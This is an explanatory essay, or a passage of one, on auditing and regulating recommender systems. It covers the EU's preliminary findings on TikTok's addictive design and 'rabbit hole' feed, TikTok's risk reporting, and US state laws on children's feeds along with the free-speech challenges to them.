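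The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt has suggested creating a market for information about recommender systems. Auditors would report undesirable effects to users, and counter-auditors would expose problems with the auditors. He reasons that people find it hard to tell how a system affects their decisions, so they can't punish a harmful one by leaving it. The harm might be as slow and hard to trace as lead poisoning. People should therefore be willing to pay someone to investigate.

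Steinhardt also doubts that most users could understand such audits or tell which auditors to trust, and doesn't know whether anything similar has worked in medicine or food safety. The proposal addresses a weakness of Article 37, because the auditors would work for users and rival auditors would profit from finding their mistakes. But a counter-auditor needs the evidence behind an audit to find those mistakes, and platforms can remove confidential information from the reports they publish. In the European Union, vetted researchers are most like counter-auditors, but nobody pays them to check audits.

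### TikTok's addictive design

The Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok on February 19, 2024, as IT-Online reports. Two of its preliminary findings, both of which TikTok disputes, concern the balance between viewing time and users' well-being.

In February 2026, the Commission found that infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender system made TikTok addictive. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) notes that the DSA neither prohibits nor defines addictive design. The case therefore depends on whether TikTok properly assessed and reduced the risks under Articles 34 and 35.

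The European Commission argues in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) that a constant supply of new videos feeds the urge to keep scrolling and puts users on "autopilot", which may lead to compulsive behaviour. According to the Commission, TikTok disregarded signs of such behaviour, including how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it. Those signs matter because total viewing time can't distinguish compulsive use from lasting interest, as Kleinberg and colleagues showed with their model. The Commission also considered TikTok's safeguards weak because users can easily dismiss the screen-time tools and parents need time and skill to set up the parental controls.

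The Commission drew on TikTok's risk assessments, its internal data and documents, its answers to requests for information, published research and interviews with experts, including specialists in behavioural addiction. It wants TikTok to change the basic design of the service, for instance by disabling infinite scroll over time, adding effective breaks and adapting the recommender system. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

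### TikTok's "rabbit holes"

The European Commission's preliminary finding of November 6, 2026, concerns TikTok's recommender system itself. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. This can be harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Officials cited in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) said this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged the engagement-based recommendations of a major social media platform.

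Investigators deliberately chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" videos. One such video may be harmless, but officials argue that hundreds in a row can damage a young or vulnerable person's mental health. Removing banned content would not prevent this harm, which comes from how the system selects and repeats permitted content.

The Commission's criticism of TikTok's "not interested" button is the closest it has come to identifying a trade-off. According to the press release, as Bot Mutiny reports, TikTok gives viewing time (a revealed preference) priority over a user's request for fewer videos of a certain kind (a stated preference) when the two conflict. A made-up scoring rule shows how this can happen even when the button works as designed. Suppose each extra second of expected viewing adds 1 point and a tap on "not interested" subtracts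 10. If a user is expected to watch dieting videos for 15 seconds longer than other videos, the dieting videos will still score 5 points higher after the tap.

If the finding is right, viewing time usually prevails over the button, but the Commission has not published how much viewing TikTok would lose by respecting the button or how much better users would feel. Why viewing time prevails is also unclear. Officials say the button stops working after a while, which could mean that TikTok deliberately lets the penalty expire, or that its models relearn the user's old preferences from what the user watches next.

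According to Martin, investigators obtained internal documents and data from TikTok and studied about 20,000 videos. Psychiatrists, psychologists and system design specialists helped them. One official said they "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". This is plausible for a finding about what the feed does, because Le and colleagues also filled a TikTok feed with sad mental health videos without seeing any code. The Commission keeps its specific testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them. Outsiders therefore can't yet judge how realistic the tests were or how often ordinary users end up in such feeds.

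Independent evidence is consistent with these findings. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* (Dittmer, 2026) describes Amnesty International research in which a child's account went from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, some including suicidal thoughts, in less than an hour. Amnesty isn't neutral, since it has campaigned for changes to TikTok's design. A test account can also show only what TikTok recommends, not how those videos affect a child.

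TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). The company said they distort how the platform works and that the platform gives users direct control over what they see.

### What TikTok's own risk report leaves out

TikTok had written about this risk itself. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examines the company's 2025 risk assessment, which admits that repeatedly viewing "Concentrated Content" may harm well-being even when every video follows the rules. The report then combines this risk with extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges, and gives the whole category one set of ratings:

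| | TikTok's rating |
|---|---|
| Severity | Medium-High |
| Probability | Likely |
| Risk before safeguards | Medium-High |
| Risk after safeguards | Medium |

The report discusses minors and adults separately but does not rate them separately, so a reader can't tell whether the safeguards reduced the risk for teenagers or mainly for adults.

TikTok's main safeguard is "dispersion", which means not showing many similar videos in a row on themes that may cause problems when people watch them repeatedly. A stricter limit on repetition would protect vulnerable users but might also remove videos that others want to watch. Isola notes that TikTok doesn't disclose the limit. TikTok writes only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information".

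To support the lower rating after safeguards, TikTok cites the number of videos it removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion applies to videos that don't break the rules, so the removals are no evidence that dispersion works. Isola finds that TikTok measures how many people use tools such as the "not interested" button rather than what effect the tools have. An auditor could ask how many similar videos users receive in a row, with and without dispersion.

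According to Martin, Bloomberg reported on an internal TikTok review of a control group of about 10 percent of users, from whom the company withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. TikTok may therefore already have the data to compare this group with other users and measure how the changes affected both exposure and viewing time.

The control group included Chase Nasca, who died by suicide in February 2022, aged 16. He had been watching one video after another about sadness and suicide. His case counts against running long-term holdouts for every kind of change, though it doesn't establish that the feed caused his death or that the withheld changes would have prevented it. A company can't easily justify withholding a safeguard from users, especially minors, to measure its effect when it already has good reason to think the safeguard protects people from serious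 harm.

### Proposed changes and the state of the case

The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly say they want, stop using viewing time as an indicator, make its controls easier to find and test the algorithm regularly. Dropping viewing time is a crude remedy, because TikTok might then depend more on likes, which can also lead to rabbit holes. If the trade-off is as Cunningham describes, giving moderately more weight to explicit choices might deliver much of the benefit with a small loss of viewing. TikTok could settle the question through regular tests if it measures well-being as well as use.

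In September 2026, the Commission also proposed a KIDS Act, which would stop platforms from relying "solely" on engagement signals when recommending content to children. Officials told Martin that the TikTok investigation directly inspired this provision. If the rule only requires platforms to use some other signal as well, a company could comply by adding a prediction of users' survey answers with so little weight that it hardly ever changed the order of recommendations.

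TikTok can now examine the evidence and reply in writing, and the Commission will consult a board of national regulators. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine TikTok up to 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover. Stokel-Walker mentions a reported sales target of $186 billion for TikTok's owner, ByteDance, in 2025, which would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion. AsiaOne's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026) reports that a fine could come in 2027.

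This was the fifth preliminary finding against TikTok, according to *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) by the German digital rights group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie. The group complains that TikTok has not yet faced far-reaching consequences. TikTok did settle the advertising part of the investigation with binding commitments in December 2025.

Dittmer blames the slow pace on the DSA's reliance on platforms' own risk reports, which leaves regulators to prove a breach without clear standards. She wants binding design standards and a requirement that companies prove they comply. Such standards would help with repetition, because a regulator could set a limit and count videos. A standard for the balance between viewing and well-being would be harder to write, because the best achievable balance differs between platforms and only the company knows which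 alternatives it has tested.

### State laws in the United States

Several American states, including Minnesota, restrict the feeds that children can see. Minnesota also requires platforms to publish information about their ranking.

| Law | Main requirement | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Minnesota, 2024 | Publish how ranking uses quality and users' stated preferences, and the results of experiments | Effective July 1, 2025; NetChoice has sued |
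| Minnesota, 2026 amendment | No addictive features in accounts of under-16s | Enacted |
| New York, 2024 | No addictive feeds for under-18s without a parent's consent | Takes effect 180 days after final rules |
| California, 2026 | No addictive feeds, endless scroll or autoplay for under-16s | Due January 1, 2027; Google, Meta and TikTok have sued |

The Minnesota Legislature's *Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act* (2024) is more useful for finding trade-offs than anything in Article 27. Its central section, *Transparency Requirements for Social Media Platforms* (2025), requires a platform to explain how it assesses the quality of content and users' expressed preferences, and how it weights those assessments "in relation to other signals". TikTok, for example, would have to explain how taps on "not interested" count relative to viewing time, not just say that it considers them, although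 the law doesn't clearly require a number.

Platforms must also describe every product experiment on 1,000 or more users and report the results for every condition tested. The results must cover how much people viewed or engaged with content that they rated as high or low quality, that matched or contradicted their expressed preferences, or that broke the platform's rules. The public could therefore learn that a company had found that one version showed people more of what they valued, but launched a different one.

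The law does not require the company to publish the effect on total viewing time or revenue, so readers might see what users lost but not what the company gained. It also does not clearly require a company to ask users about quality, and one that never asks could report that it has no such results. A company that runs thousands of experiments could bury the important ones in a very long list.

Other parts of the law would help auditors find losses that don't show up in averages. Platforms have to publish statistics on time spent and other activity at several percentiles, up to the 99.9th, and the number of notifications people receive in each hour between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. An auditor could then see whether a small rise in average use came from everyone or from a few people who already used the app for many hours a day.

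MLex's *NetChoice sues Minnesota over social media disclosure law* (2025) reports that NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, sued to block part of the law as it took effect. The legislature has since kept the disclosure duties and added to them. Starting in July 2027, the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 111--H.F.No. 4138* will also require platforms to explain how they estimate users' ages.

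The same amendment bans infinite scroll, autoplay, like counts and feeds based on personal information from the accounts of children under 16. Once a new user has spent 25 hours on a platform within six months, the platform must estimate their age and treat them as a child unless it is at least 80 percent confident that they are 16 or older. At 50 hours, the threshold rises to 90 percent. A higher threshold protects more children but also takes personalised feeds away from more adults, a trade-off the legislature made publicly by publishing the thresholds.

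New York's SAFE for Kids Act similarly requires a parent's consent before a platform uses data about minors to select or order the posts in their feeds. The state's attorney general proposed detailed rules in September 2025. California's Assembly Bill 1709 (Bonk, 2026, *Google, Meta and TikTok are all suing California*) bans addictive feeds for under-16s outright. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Google, Meta and TikTok sue California over law designed to protect children* that Google, Meta and TikTok filed separate suits in November.

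These restrictions could reduce harm without revealing anything about a platform's priorities. A company that switches children to a feed of accounts they follow doesn't have to disclose any harm the personalised feed did to them. But if one state's law takes effect before its neighbours', researchers could look for that harm by comparing children's sleep or well-being on either side of the border, as long as they start collecting data beforehand.

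### Trade secrets, gaming and free speech

Companies object that detailed disclosure would help their competitors. This is a good reason to withhold trained models and users' data, but a weaker reason to withhold the overall results of an experiment. A rival who learned that a stronger "not interested" penalty reduced viewing by 1 percent would still have to build the system. X has published its ranking weights twice, so at least one company considers the commercial risk acceptable. The DSA addresses companies' concern by giving regulators and vetted researchers access to sensitive data without making it public.

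Disclosure can also help people game a ranking, as X argued when it withheld its weights. But the result of a finished experiment is harder to exploit than a weight or a moderation threshold, especially if the company rejected the version it tested. The Commission also worries that platforms could exploit what it discloses, and its secrecy has a similar drawback, since the public has to trust its summary of the TikTok tests.

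In the United States, the main objection is free speech. On this view, choosing what to show people is an editorial decision, and a newspaper wouldn't have to publish how it weighs one story against another. NetChoice argues that Minnesota's law "weaponizes transparency to compel speech" and pressures companies to adopt designs the state prefers. The Disruptive Competition Project's *Minnesota Bills Miss the Mark and Could Leave Users in Dark* had earlier criticised the bill's broad language and "overbearing transparency requirements".

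One reply is that a disclosure law doesn't regulate how platforms rank content. American courts have long allowed states to make businesses disclose purely factual, uncontroversial information about their services if the burden isn't excessive. A viewing statistic seems to qualify. But in 2024 a federal appeals court sided with X against parts of a California law that made platforms report how they defined categories such as hate speech, because those parts forced platforms to give opinions on contested subjects. Minnesota's requirement to report experiments is less vulnerable to this argument, since users decide what counts as high quality. Its requirement to explain how the platform itself assesses quality is more like the California requirements.

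Minnesota has responded to a similar challenge to a separate law requiring cigarette-style warnings on social media. The state's attorney general argued that there was "little risk that the Act will chill speech", according to MediaPost's *Minnesota Presses Judge To Reject Challenge To Warning Label Mandate* (2026). A fixed warning and a report on a company's own experiments are different kinds of compelled speech, so a ruling on one wouldn't necessarily settle the other.

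Restrictions on feeds are harder to defend as mere disclosure requirements. TikTok told Ortutay that California's law interferes with the "protected practice of curating content based on user preferences", which bookshops and television networks also follow. That description doesn't distinguish what users say they want from what they keep watching, a distinction central to the European case.

In 2024 the US Supreme Court treated a platform's decisions about which posts to show under its own content standards as expressive, but it left open whether feeds that respond only to users' behaviour are protected speech. A company therefore weakens its claim to be exercising editorial judgement if it says its feed merely reflects users' behaviour, while an auditor may strengthen that claim by proving that the feed's weights express the company's own view of what matters.
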